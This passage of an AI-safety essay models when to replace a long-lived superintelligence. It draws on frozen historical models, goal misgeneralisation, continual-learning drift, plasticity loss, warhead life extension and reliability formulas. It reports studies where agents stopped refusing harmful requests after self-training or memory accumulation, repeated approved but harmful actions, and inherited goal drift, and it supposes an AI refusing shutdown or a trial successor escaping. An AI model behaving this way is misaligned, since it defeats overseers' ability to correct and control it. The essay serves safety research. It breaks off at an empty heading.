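The comparison exaggerates how far the models differ in general, because the researchers deliberately chose contested practices and made GPT-5.5 pick a side, which it had avoided doing in 94 of 300 trial answers. Talkie is also an unreliable guide to what people thought in 1930. Its verdicts matched the majority in the oldest available polls on only five of eight questions, hardly better than chance, though those polls were taken after 1930. Yakura and colleagues warn against treating the model as a person from that time, since its sources come mostly from people who could write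 and get published.

Tests on neutral topics may not reveal outdated attitudes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", two of them wrote antisemitic newspaper columns, one with invented population figures. Given a neutral opening for a news item, the larger of the two wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, so they don't show how often the prejudice appears, but an overseer who tested only neutral topics could easily have missed it.

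Outdated values are less dangerous in a corrigible AI than in one that acts on its own judgement, because people can tell a corrigible AI what they want now. It can also read opinion polls and new laws. But instructions never cover everything. If asked to improve discipline in schools, an AI with talkie's views might recommend beating children unless someone had thought to forbid it. Looking up current opinion would prevent this only if the AI gave that opinion priority over the values it absorbed in training.

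### When dispositions generalise wrongly

A system can behave perfectly in training for the wrong reason. In a standard example, researchers trained an AI to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character crosses an obstacle course to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers later moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles as well as before. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

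More knowledge wouldn't have solved the problem, because an AI disposed to move right will do so even if someone tells it where the coin is.

Corrigibility could fail in the same way. Suppose engineers in 1930 had built an AI to obey the League of Nations, and it had passed every test they could devise. It might have learned to obey whichever body legitimately represented the world's governments, or to obey whoever held the League's passwords. Both dispositions would have produced the same behaviour in 1930. After the League dissolved itself in 1946, the AI's training would have determined whether it obeyed the United Nations or a former clerk with the passwords, even if it knew the League was gone. Over several centuries, the institution in charge of a superintelligence may well change name, split or lose its legitimacy more than once.

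Some dispositions should age better than others. An AI needs to know little about who governs or what people believe to report its own mistakes, so that habit could carry over to a very different world. A rule to protect the public from dangerous technology depends on what counts as dangerous, which changes. The distinction is reasonable, but nobody appears to have tested it or published measurements of whether a frozen model becomes less honest or easier to misuse over time. The studies of law and moral views come close, but they measure knowledge and opinion, not safety.

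This would be fairly easy to measure, since Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models. Researchers could give Claude Opus 3 safety tests written for the conditions of 2024 and of each later year, and see whether it behaves worse on the later ones. They would have to reword the old tests first. As Zhang and colleagues found with scientific papers, a model may do better on texts from before its training cutoff simply because it has seen them, and its lower scores on later tests could then be mistaken for a decline in safety.

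### A target that stands still

Weights that never change help an attacker who wants an AI to do something its overseers forbid. An attack that works once will keep working on every copy until someone changes the safeguards around the system. Failed attempts help too, because they rule out methods. Someone who stole the weights could practise attacks in private for years.

Whether the danger from attackers rises as a system ages depends mostly on how fast their abilities grow. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers have a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe in the system's first year, and that better methods and cheaper computing double the annual chance every ten years. The annual chance would reach 0.032% after 50 years and about 1% after 100. If the attackers never improved, it would stay at 0.001%. The estimated risk might even fall, since a system that has resisted decades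 of serious attacks is probably more robust than its makers could have known at the start.

### Dangers the system can't recognise or counter

Capability lag matters even if no other superintelligence exists, because an old system may fail to notice a danger or be unable to deal with it.

Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants. They were much safer than earlier ones because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Scientists did not warn until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. An AI with the knowledge of 1930 that screened new chemicals for poison, fire and explosion would have approved them. An AI with the same knowledge that guarded against new weapons would have treated a large order of uranium as ordinary business, because people used the metal mainly to colour glass and ceramics before the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938.

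An unchanged system can use retrieval to learn about a new danger, but only if someone has discovered it and published the finding, and the system can understand the new science.

The model talkie can help test how well a fixed system learns a new subject from examples, because its training texts date from before 1931, when nobody had written a program in a modern computer language. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on the same texts a few example Python programs, then up to 100 attempts at each of a set of new problems. The models solved few of them, far fewer than modern models did. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model had a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

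But the success rate rose slowly and steadily as the models were trained with more computation. A superintelligence could probably learn a great deal about fields that didn't exist when it was built. If its weights were fixed, though, it would have to keep all this new learning in notes and retrieved documents, and its basic ability to use them would stay the same.

An unchanged system may recognise a new danger but respond too slowly to stop it. It might need a month to design a treatment for an engineered virus that a newer system could stop in a day. Only threats that grow with human technology can outgrow a fixed system's abilities in this way. Natural threats such as asteroids don't get harder to handle, so an AI that can deflect an asteroid in its first year can still do so in its hundredth.

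If the AI does most of the world's research itself, new technology may never get far beyond what it understands, which would keep the lag small. But the AI could still understand an invention without foreseeing its effects. The chemists who made chlorofluorocarbons understood the molecules well but didn't foresee that they would damage the ozone layer.

The old system has little advantage in knowledge to make up for this lag. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, found that recent reasoning models score above 90% on its knowledge and fill-in-the-blank tasks. Talkie was only modestly good even at matching the style of a particular decade. A successor can learn nearly everything its predecessor knew about the past, along with later events that the predecessor's training can't include.

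### Does the yearly danger level off?

The best replacement interval depends heavily on whether h(a) keeps rising with age or reaches a ceiling. The most direct evidence comes from Levine and colleagues, who measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times* were under the model talkie. They converted the probability talkie assigned to each description into bits of surprise (each halving of the probability adds one bit) and divided by the description's length in bytes, which for English is roughly the number of characters. If a 100-character description scores 0.1 bits per byte higher than another of the same length, it has ten more bits of surprise, so talkie assigned it a probability about a thousand times lower.

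Surprise increased for events after 1930, most of all for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise in the historical models began to rise around their cutoffs and settled at a higher level. In Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model that had probably seen nearly all the events in training, surprise stayed flat or fell slightly. The rise in the historical models therefore comes from their cutoffs, not from recent events being harder to predict in themselves.

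These results suggest that a system becomes badly out of date within a few decades, and that later decades add little. There are reasons to doubt that its danger follows the same course:

- The measure may have a ceiling. Once a description is full of people, countries and machines that the model has never heard of, replacing them with even stranger ones can't make it much more surprising.
- Luo and colleagues took their descriptions from Wikipedia, whose editors write about 1750 and 2010 in the same present-day English. The test therefore leaves out most of the effect of changing language.
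- Talkie's leaked knowledge of the Second World War may have held down its surprise at the 1940s, which would make the rise in the next two decades look steeper and later than it was.
- A model can be very surprised by an election result and still behave safely, or misread an ordinary instruction without being surprised at all.

Records of catastrophic failures couldn't settle the question in time either. All the figures in the table below are invented. The hazard rate stays constant in the first row, rises for 20 years and then levels off in the second, and keeps rising at the same rate in the third.

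| Hazard rate | Age 0 | Age 20 | Age 50 | Age 100 | Total risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 2% |
| Rises, then levels off | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 9% |
| Keeps rising | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.22% | 0.42% | 20% |

The systems in the last two rows have identical risk for the first 20 years, about 1.2% in total, but over a century one is more than twice as dangerous as the other. Even at age 50, when their hazard rates are 0.10% and 0.22%, either system would most likely have had no catastrophe. Overseers would therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as repeated safety tests, to tell them apart.

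On present evidence, the danger from missing knowledge probably levels off, and retrieval can lower it further. The danger from attackers and new technology should keep rising as long as the rest of the world advances. The risk from the system's dispositions has not been measured, and it may come in jumps, when an institution falls or a new technology spreads, rather than growing smoothly with age. Overall, the danger most plausibly rises fairly quickly at first, then more slowly but without stopping.

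The timing is even less certain than the shape. Talkie's surprise levelled off after several decades of change at the twentieth century's pace. If a superintelligence speeds up science tenfold, the same amount of change could take a few years.

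## Can an old system be maintained without replacing it?

People can update an ageing AI without replacing it by giving it current documents, letting it keep notes, correcting single facts in its weights or training it further. If this kept the hazard rate h(a) from rising, humanity could wait much longer between redesigns. But each method can also change how the system behaves, and so bring back the drift that long intervals should prevent.

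### What each kind of update changes

| Method | What it changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The documents the system reads before it answers | Withdraw the documents |
| Long-term memory | The notes the system keeps from earlier work | Delete the notes |
| Editing a fact | A small, chosen set of weights | Restore the old values |
| Continued training | Potentially all the weights | Restore an earlier copy and lose what the system has learned since |

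In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. The passages don't affect later tasks unless the software finds them again. The model may also fail to use what it reads. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes agents that act on an outdated version of a fact even when the text they read includes the current version, a failure that better searching can't fix. Suppose an AI's overseers give it permission in March to approve payments and withdraw that permission in June. The AI could have both messages in view and still approve a payment in July.

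After a task, a system with long-term memory also records what happened and what worked, and software later retrieves the notes that seem relevant. As with retrieval, the weights stay the same, but the system's behaviour comes to depend on a growing body of text that it wrote itself. Overseers can at least read the notes, which is much harder to do with weights.

To edit a single fact, engineers find the weights that contribute most to one answer, calculate a small change that produces a different answer, and check that unrelated answers haven't changed. This suits isolated facts, such as the name of a minister, but most facts have consequences that the edit can miss. An edited model might say that a German tenant can now object to a landlord's notice by email, yet still conclude that a tenant who did so must move out. Dispositions such as honesty are even harder to edit, because there may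 be no small set of weights that produces them.

Continued training adjusts a model's weights step by step to make the desired answers to new examples more likely. The same weights serve many tasks, so a change that helps with one can harm another. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In a collision, a few new examples strongly contradict something the model was confident about, and its old behaviour suffers abruptly. In erosion, many examples each push slightly in the same direction. For instance, suppose a model that has learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter is then trained on worked solutions to maths problems. Each solution makes openings such as "To solve this" slightly more likely, until the model begins to answer multiple-choice questions that way too.

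Skipping the most contradictory training examples reduced collisions but left erosion almost unchanged. Giving the new material a different answer format reduced erosion more, because most of the damage then affected only that format. Erosion is probably the greater worry for a system that must last centuries, because no single update looks dangerous.

Forgetting remains a problem for today's models. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) warns that each round of updates to a deployed model can erode what earlier rounds established. It cites a study in which language models declined in knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as researchers kept fine-tuning them, and larger models declined more. Several studies had found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, but in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), models that handle both images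 and text still forgot earlier tasks when trained this way. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model, didn't prevent the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn.

Models can lose their safety training in the same way. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after they trained on tasks they had generated, and every one became less safe. Safety declined gradually in two models that the researchers followed over 200 training steps. An agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

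### Drift through memory

A system's behaviour can drift because of notes it writes for itself, even if its weights don't change. Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of programming problems and write down strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

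A system that keeps notes about what worked can also learn to repeat whatever earned approval. In another test, the researchers gave agents a history of past cases with the feedback on each. When a user said they had been shot, one medical agent only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5, chose actions that had succeeded before but harmed the people they served. The researchers wrote these histories by hand to test for the problem, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower.

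Even accurate notes can affect an agent's work on unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents stored notes about users' personalities, such as impatience or thrift, and then set them tasks to which these traits were irrelevant. The agents chose worse settings for their tools at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the notes were neutral. All eight models had the problem, and neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant notes fully solved it. The scenarios were refined over several rounds as a stress test, so these rates are likely to be higher than in normal use.

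Summarising adds another source of error. Memory systems condense old notes to save space, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries can drift from the original facts. An AI might start with the note "Ask the overseers before cutting power to any district, even in an emergency". One summary could shorten this to "Ask before cutting power", and a later one could change it to "Ask before cutting power if there is time".

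Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that agents can also pick up drift from another system's record. They told agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while other messages urged them to cut emissions. The older GPT-4o-mini gradually abandoned its goal, while all the newer models held to it for 30 steps. But several newer models continued the drift when they took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and could see its record. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better, but the result suggests that a redesign may not remove drift if the successor inherits its predecessor's record.

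Drift through memory is easier to reverse than drift in the weights. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe behaviour fell substantially when researchers removed the accumulated memory. Overseers could therefore test an old AI regularly with and without its notes. But after fifty years, the notes would hold most of what the system knew about that period, so deleting them would leave it badly out of date. It might be better to discard the summaries and rebuild them from the original records, if someone has kept these.

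### When do patches amount to a redesign?

Under the definition used so far, a redesign means training a new system to replace the old one, so updates alone never count as a redesign. But enough updates could make the system as different from the original as any successor, without anyone having checked it as a new system.

Suppose overseers approve any update that changes at most 1% of an AI's answers to a fixed set of test questions. After 50 updates, half the answers could differ from the original ones even though every update passed. The overseers could instead limit the total change since the last version they examined in full. With a limit of 10%, the tenth such update would trigger an examination as thorough as the one for a successor.

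Overseers should consider how much each changed answer matters, as well as how many answers changed. A single change from accepting shutdown to refusing it should trigger a full examination, even though many changes of wording may be harmless. Updates that seem safe separately can also be dangerous together. For example, one might allow the AI to move money, and another might add a note that it should pay urgent bills without asking. Each could pass its own test, so overseers need to test the whole system with all its updates in place.

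The calculation of total risk should also include maintenance. A system updated weekly receives 1,040 updates in 20 years. If each update had a 0.001% chance (an invented figure) of leading to permanent loss of control, together they would add a risk of about 1%, as much as one redesign with p = 1%.

### Do complex systems wear out as they adapt?

The economist Robin Hanson argues on the blog Overcoming Bias that most complex systems decay because they adapt. A car has separate parts, so an owner who pays enough can replace them one by one and keep it in nearly original condition. But the parts of a firm or a large program depend on one another in complicated ways, and each adaptation tends to add more connections, which makes the system more fragile and harder to adapt. Hanson sees the same tendency in human brains, empires, legal systems and machine learning models, which usually learn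 a new domain less easily after training in a different one. Programmers sometimes say they have stopped the decay by reorganising their code, but Hanson thinks this mostly happens in small, simple systems, in stable environments or at enormous cost.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson applied this idea to ems, which are software copies of scanned human brains. He guessed that an em would grow fragile after a few subjective centuries, meaning centuries as the em experiences them, and that people would then replace it with a copy of a fresh scan of a young human. An em running a thousand times faster than a brain would reach 300 subjective years in under four months. If a superintelligence aged in the same way, the best time to replace it would depend on how much it had adapted, and calendar years would be a poor guide.

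Hanson also doubts the common picture of a superintelligence as an eternal mind that improves without limit and preserves its values, because people who imagine it probably haven't considered this kind of decay. But Hanson acknowledges one clear exception to such decay, which is that some generalist species seem to have kept their ability to adapt over immense periods. If every species had steadily lost it, life would have died out. Hanson's preferred explanation is that preventing decay in species has required large evolutionary sacrifices, while individual animals still age and die. This suggests that a long-lived arrangement might involve replacing individual AIs and concentrating on preserving something else, such as the procedure for checking them.

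The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagreed in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015), pointing to old programs that had improved through constant change. Programmers had kept patching the web server Apache, whose name came from a pun on "a patchy server". The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, began as a way to run Unix on personal computers and later became the basis of Android phones. By 2015 it had more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers. Java programmers still used components from 1998, which updates had made more flexible.

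Lemire argues that old software can be maintained mainly because it is modular. If a phone produces no sound, the fault is probably in the few thousand lines of code that control the sound chip, and programmers can fix those without touching the rest. Testing and careful records of changes help too. Lemire also argues that if updates wore software out, heavily developed programs would age faster than rarely changed ones, and experience suggests the opposite. He therefore expects older AIs to be better than younger ones at most things, and sees no reason why an AI could not be practically immortal.

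In *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson separates a system's content, which people can easily add or change without changing the rest, from its architecture, which is everything else. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture becomes to change. On this view, Linux lasted because its core design suited a stable problem, but when a new environment needs a different architecture, people mostly have to start again. Hanson points out that some companies were replacing the old database Oracle with newer products, and Lemire had said this wasn't because Oracle had got worse.

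Linux and Apache are good evidence that the number of changes alone doesn't wear a system out. But they are famous because they survived, so a fair test would also include the many old programs that people abandoned. The Java example fits both positions, since programmers added a great deal while keeping the old components working. In the case of Oracle, the two authors may agree about the facts. A program can keep all its old abilities and still be unsuited to new conditions, and its owner may then have to replace it, just as if it had lost those abilities.

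None of these programs had to preserve a purpose. Linux's developers could welcome its move from personal computers to phones, but a corrigible AI that found a new purpose for itself would have drifted. In a comment on Lemire's post, Ben Babcock compared a constantly updated AI to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced every plank over the years. Eventually, none of the AI's original code might remain. That is harmless in an ordinary program if everything still works, but an AI's overseers also need to know that it is still obedient.

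It is unclear whether Hanson's distinction applies to neural networks. A commenter on *Can you think of exceptions?* (Overcoming Bias) objects that neural networks have very little architecture compared with hand-written programs, and that human brains improve for decades while learning one task after another. Experiments on artificial networks provide more direct evidence.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

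Neural networks can lose *plasticity*, the ability to learn new things, as training goes on. This is different from forgetting, in which they lose old abilities. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, networks got up to 88% of test pictures right. By the 2,000th task, they learned about as well as a far simpler linear network, and some did worse.

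In related experiments, many of the networks' computing elements, called units, had become almost permanently inactive. The researchers addressed this with *continual backpropagation*, which resets a tiny share of little-used units to random starting values at each step. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn for as long as the experiments ran. The usual practice at the time was to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together, which counts as replacement here.

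This remedy has not worked well in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained image-recognition transformers on 200 successive tasks and found that continual backpropagation helped only marginally. Methods that control the size or direction of each update worked much better.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (weights), not counting those that represent vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned, then threw the copy away. At first the larger models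 got better at learning Vietnamese, because knowing other languages helped. Eventually all of them got worse. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before this began, T*, grew with the number of parameters, P, roughly as

T* = 0.000013 × P^0.83.

A model twice the size can therefore train on about 1.8 times as many tokens before the decline begins. By this formula, the decline would begin after 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with one billion parameters and after about 9 trillion in one with seven billion. The effect was fairly small, and the formula may not hold for models thousands of times larger than those tested. Inactive units, growing weights and faulty attention patterns accompanied the decline in some models, but none of them explained it in every model.

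Neural networks lose more plasticity when their tasks change abruptly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), Liu and Mou found much less loss when they blended each task gradually into the next, which is how word meanings and customs usually change. Many earlier experiments probably exaggerated the danger by switching tasks abruptly. But gradual change doesn't prevent the loss entirely. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three small models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these lost plasticity too.

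Developers can also prepare a model for later learning. *Weight decay* is a setting that shrinks a network's weights slightly at each training step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that models with up to 4 billion parameters learned reasoning, language and safety tasks better in later training if their first training had used more weight decay than usual. Some of the models trained with more weight decay were slightly worse than others before the later training, so a developer who compared them only at that point could have chosen one that was harder to improve.

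Ren and colleagues traced part of the loss to the *readout*, the final component, which turns a model's internal state into words. All the signals that train the earlier layers pass through it. After long training on medical research papers, models became slower to learn mathematics, programming and general question answering, but not medicine. Restoring the original readout recovered some of the lost ability. The researchers restored it to diagnose the problem and don't recommend doing so as a repair, since they haven't shown how to do it without losing what the model has learned.

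Researchers can now delay and partly reverse an AI's loss of ability to learn, but no one has shown how to prevent it in a large language model over decades of training. This matters for obedience as well as skill, because if overseers rely on further training to correct an AI, one that learns more slowly will be harder to correct. But if the AI is made to learn more easily, harmful training may also change it more easily.

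### Nuclear warheads since 1992

The United States has faced a similar choice between maintaining and replacing its nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, designers gave warheads fairly short lives because they expected to replace them with better models. That practice ended when the country stopped explosive testing in 1992, as the Star-Bulletin's *Panel sees no need to upgrade aging US A-bombs* (2009) explains. Since then, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the warheads, has refurbished old ones. Its page *Life Extension Programs* gives the goal as 20 to 30 more years of service. Engineers replace parts before they fail, using nearly identical parts or ones that do the same job in the same space.

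The alternative was the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new generation of weapons proposed by the George W. Bush administration. New designs could be easier to make and have wider safety margins. Kristensen and Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists write that the NNSA, the weapons laboratories, the defence secretary and the military's Strategic Command all argued for replacing some or all of the old warheads. One of their reasons was that small changes were building up. Lobsenz reported that, according to officials, even limited changes from ageing and remanufactured parts raised serious questions about reliability, which nobody could now settle with a test explosion. The government cancelled the programme in 2009.

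JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, examined both kinds of ageing. In 2006 it concluded that most types of the warheads' plutonium cores would last at least a century. Its *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009) addressed the accumulated changes. It found no evidence that ageing and refurbishment had made the warheads in service riskier to certify, and concluded that similar refurbishment could keep them going for decades.

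Maintenance succeeded here, but JASON attributed that success to the skill of the people doing the work, and warned that inspections were becoming inadequate and that expertise was under threat. It also noted that some new safety features inside missile warheads would require parts from other weapons or new designs. An old AI might have the same limitation if its overseers wanted a safeguard that its design couldn't accommodate.

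JASON also found that how hard a warhead is to certify depends on the details of its design and its safety margins, not simply on whether engineers call the work refurbishment or replacement. Maintenance can come close to redesign. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ambitious Warhead Life Extension Programs* describes official concern about a life extension that would refurbish many parts, add safety features and change the design all at once, a combination no earlier life extension had tried.

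Refurbishment also depended on skills that had disappeared. The W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, contains a secret material code-named Fogbank. When the NNSA needed more, it found that it had kept few records of the 1980s manufacturing process and that nearly all the experts had left. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2009 report by the US congressional audit office, the agency spent $69 million on the problem, and the first refurbished W76 was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. Engineers later discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity that modern cleaning removed. The original makers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so even complete records of what they knew might not have been enough.

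The United States is again developing new nuclear weapons while it maintains the old ones. Seapower Magazine's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026) reports that the Navy's W93 warhead programme has entered engineering and manufacturing development. The warhead is part of a programme to extend the life of the Trident missile (Satam, *U.S. Navy Advances New W93 Nuclear Warhead for Trident Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles*, 2026). A draft Senate spending bill also includes about $77 million for a bomb called the B94 (Trevithick, *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades*, 2026). Nobody has publicly confirmed what the B94 is, but the only known project that fits is a weapon for destroying bunkers. If that is right, the new bomb is being designed for a different task, which is compatible with JASON's view that the old warheads still work.

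### Where the comparison with AI fails

Unlike a warhead, an AI might learn, and it might behave well because someone is inspecting it. A long series of good inspections is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI than for a warhead. An AI also has to deal with new laws, new technology and new people in charge, while a warhead's job stays much the same from decade to decade because physics doesn't change.

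Warheads and AIs also differ in the evidence that testing provides. JASON said that confidence in the warheads rests partly on data from underground nuclear tests, which the United States has since stopped. Overseers can test an AI millions of times at little cost, but they can't safely test what it would do with a real chance to seize power. Weapons scientists can also use physical theory to predict how a slightly altered part will perform, while overseers have no comparable theory for AI.

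The AI is easier to preserve than the warhead material Fogbank in one respect, because a perfect copy of its weights can last for as long as someone looks after the data. But people are likely to lose the skills for building and checking a successor. The AI does most of the building in this scenario, so the greater concern is that its overseers will lose the ability to check the result. If redesigns were 20 years apart, someone who helped to examine one successor at 35 could lead the examination of the next at 55, but if they were 50 years apart, hardly anyone would have done it before.

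The risk per redesign, p, may therefore rise as the replacement interval grows. Overseers could stay in practice by having the AI design a trial successor every few years, which they would examine but not deploy. But a trial successor could escape, so each trial would carry some of the risk that a longer interval was supposed to reduce.

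## How often should the system be replaced to keep total risk lowest?

Maintenance may slow the rise in an old AI's hazard rate, h(a), but nobody has shown that it can stop the rise. Overseers therefore still have to decide when keeping a system has become more dangerous than redesigning it. Reliability engineers solve a similar problem for machines, such as factory pumps, that can be replaced after they fail. Their method works here with one change, which is to treat failure as permanent, because humanity can't regain control over a superintelligence after losing it.

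### How engineers time a replacement

Engineers often replace a part before it breaks, because a planned replacement costs less than a breakdown, but replacing parts too early wastes good ones. Barlow and Hunter (1960), in *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, analysed two ways to set the timing. Under the first, now known as age replacement, engineers replace a machine when it reaches a set age or fails, whichever comes first. Under the second, they replace it on a fixed schedule and repair any failures in between just enough to get it running again. Barlow and Hunter looked for the timing that keeps a machine working for the largest share of the time, and showed that the same equations also give the cheapest timing.

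The long-run cost per year of age replacement, as Nakagawa (1981) states it in *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure*, is

(c₁ × F(T) + c₂) / M(T).

Here c₂ is the cost of any replacement, c₁ is the extra cost if the machine fails first, F(T) is the probability that it fails before age T, and M(T) is the average time a machine stays in service. Suppose a new pump costs $1,000 and a breakdown adds $9,000 in damage. If a factory replaces its pumps at ten years, 20% fail before then and the average pump stays in service for 9.3 years. The cost is then (0.2 × $9,000 + $1,000) / 9.3, or about $300 a year. An engineer would repeat the calculation for other ages and choose the cheapest.

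### Risk per year when failure is permanent

The age-replacement formula averages over many machines, including those that fail and are replaced. No replacement follows a permanent loss of control, so a long-run average cost has no meaning here. The aim is instead to maximize the chance of never losing control.

Let H(T) be the hazard that a system accumulates by age T. It is the integral of h(a) from 0 to T, the continuous version of the sum h(0) + h(1) + … used earlier. The chance that the system serves for T years without a catastrophe is e^(−H(T)). The redesign goes well with probability 1 − p, which takes the same form, e^(−q), if

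q = −ln(1 − p).

For small risks q is almost equal to p. At p = 1%, for example, q is 0.01005. Humanity gets through one generation with probability e^(−(q + H(T))). A period of Y years contains Y/T generations, so the chance of keeping control throughout is e^(−Y × R(T)), where

R(T) = (q + H(T)) / T.

R(T) is the risk per year, and the best interval is the one that makes it smallest. Setting its derivative to zero gives the condition

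T × h(T) − H(T) = q.

Dividing by T and rearranging gives h(T) = R(T), so the time to redesign is when a system's current hazard equals the average yearly risk of its generation. Keeping the system another year lowers the average while the hazard is below it, and raises the average once the hazard is above it.

Auburn University's *Section 9.5 of Ebeling (The Reliability function under preventive maintenance)* multiplies survival chances over repeated cycles in the same way, but assumes that maintenance leaves a machine practically as good as new. The AI calculation includes a factor of 1 − p for the danger of each replacement, and assumes that p is the same each time and that no drift carries over from one generation to the next.

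The formula for R(T) has the same form as the cost of Barlow and Hunter's second policy, (c₁ × H(T) + c₂) / T, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = q. Nakagawa shows that when the hazard rises with age, the best interval under age replacement is never shorter than the best interval under this second policy at the same costs. The difference between the two intervals is tiny when the risk per generation is small, and is about two weeks in the example below.

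### An example over 500 years

The simplest rising hazard is a straight line, h(a) = ka, where k is the yearly increase. The accumulated hazard is then kT²/2, and the condition becomes kT²/2 = q. The best interval, written T*, is therefore

T* = √(2q / k).

At this interval, each generation's years of service carry exactly as much risk as its redesign.

Suppose p is 1% and k is 0.00001 per year squared, so the hazard rises by 0.001 percentage points each year and reaches 0.1% a year at age 100. Both values are invented. The formula gives a replacement interval of about 45 years. The next table shows the cumulative hazard from each source over 500 years and the chance of keeping control throughout.

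| Replacement interval | Hazard from redesigns | Hazard from service | Chance of keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.03 | 0.003 | 0.7% |
| 5 years | 1.01 | 0.01 | 36% |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 0.03 | 59% |
| 20 years | 0.25 | 0.05 | 74% |
| 45 years | 0.11 | 0.11 | 80% |
| 100 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 74% |
| 250 years | 0.02 | 0.63 | 52% |
| Never | 0 | 1.25 | 29% |

Redesigning the system every year would almost certainly end in disaster, and keeping one system for the whole period probably would too, but between about 20 and 100 years the exact interval matters little. If the interval is too long or too short by a factor r, the risk per year is (r + 1/r)/2 times the minimum. An interval twice or half the best one therefore raises the risk per year by only 25%, and the chance of keeping control falls from 80% to about 76%. An interval ten times too long or too short multiplies the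 risk per year by about five, and the chance of keeping control falls to 32%.

Errors in p and k matter less than errors in the interval, because the best interval, T*, depends on the square root of their ratio. If overseers estimate p at four times its true value, they will choose an interval twice as long as the best one, which raises total risk by the same 25%.

Even so, the range of plausible answers is wide. The best interval, in years, is as follows for nine invented combinations.

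| Yearly rise in hazard (k) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4.5 | 14 | 32 |
| 0.00001 | 14 | 45 | 101 |
| 0.000001 | 45 | 142 | 320 |

The calculation treats a loss of control in year 400 as just as bad as one in year 10. Nakagawa also gives a version that discounts later harms. If overseers counted a loss of control 3% less for each year it came later, the best interval in the example would be about 58 years. Discounting favours waiting because postponing a redesign also postpones its risk. Someone who thinks people in the distant future matter as much as people now will reject the discount and keep to 45 years.

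### How the shape of the hazard changes the answer

Some of the danger from a superintelligence may not depend on its age. A constant background hazard h₀ that applies to every system doesn't change the best interval, because it adds h₀T to the first term of the optimum condition and subtracts h₀T in the second. Nakagawa finds the same for machines that can fail at random as well as wear out. In the example, a background hazard of 0.02% a year would cut the chance of keeping control from 80% to 72%, but the best interval would still be 45 years. To choose the interval, overseers therefore need to know how fast the danger rises as a system ages, but not the total danger of an old system.

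A system might also stay as good as new for a while before it begins to age. If it has 20 safe years and its hazard then climbs at the same rate as before, the best replacement age is 49 years, only four years later than without the safe years. The safe years lower the average risk per year, so the current hazard reaches that average sooner once it starts to climb.

Redesign may not fully remove staleness, because a successor inherits so much from the AI it replaces. Nakagawa analyses maintenance that makes a machine younger without making it new. If each successor starts out half as stale as its predecessor was at the end, the best interval in the example falls to about 26 years. The interval shortens even though each redesign is less effective, because inherited staleness makes the system older in effect than its date suggests, and overseers have to redesign sooner to keep total risk down.

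#### When no planned redesign is worth its risk

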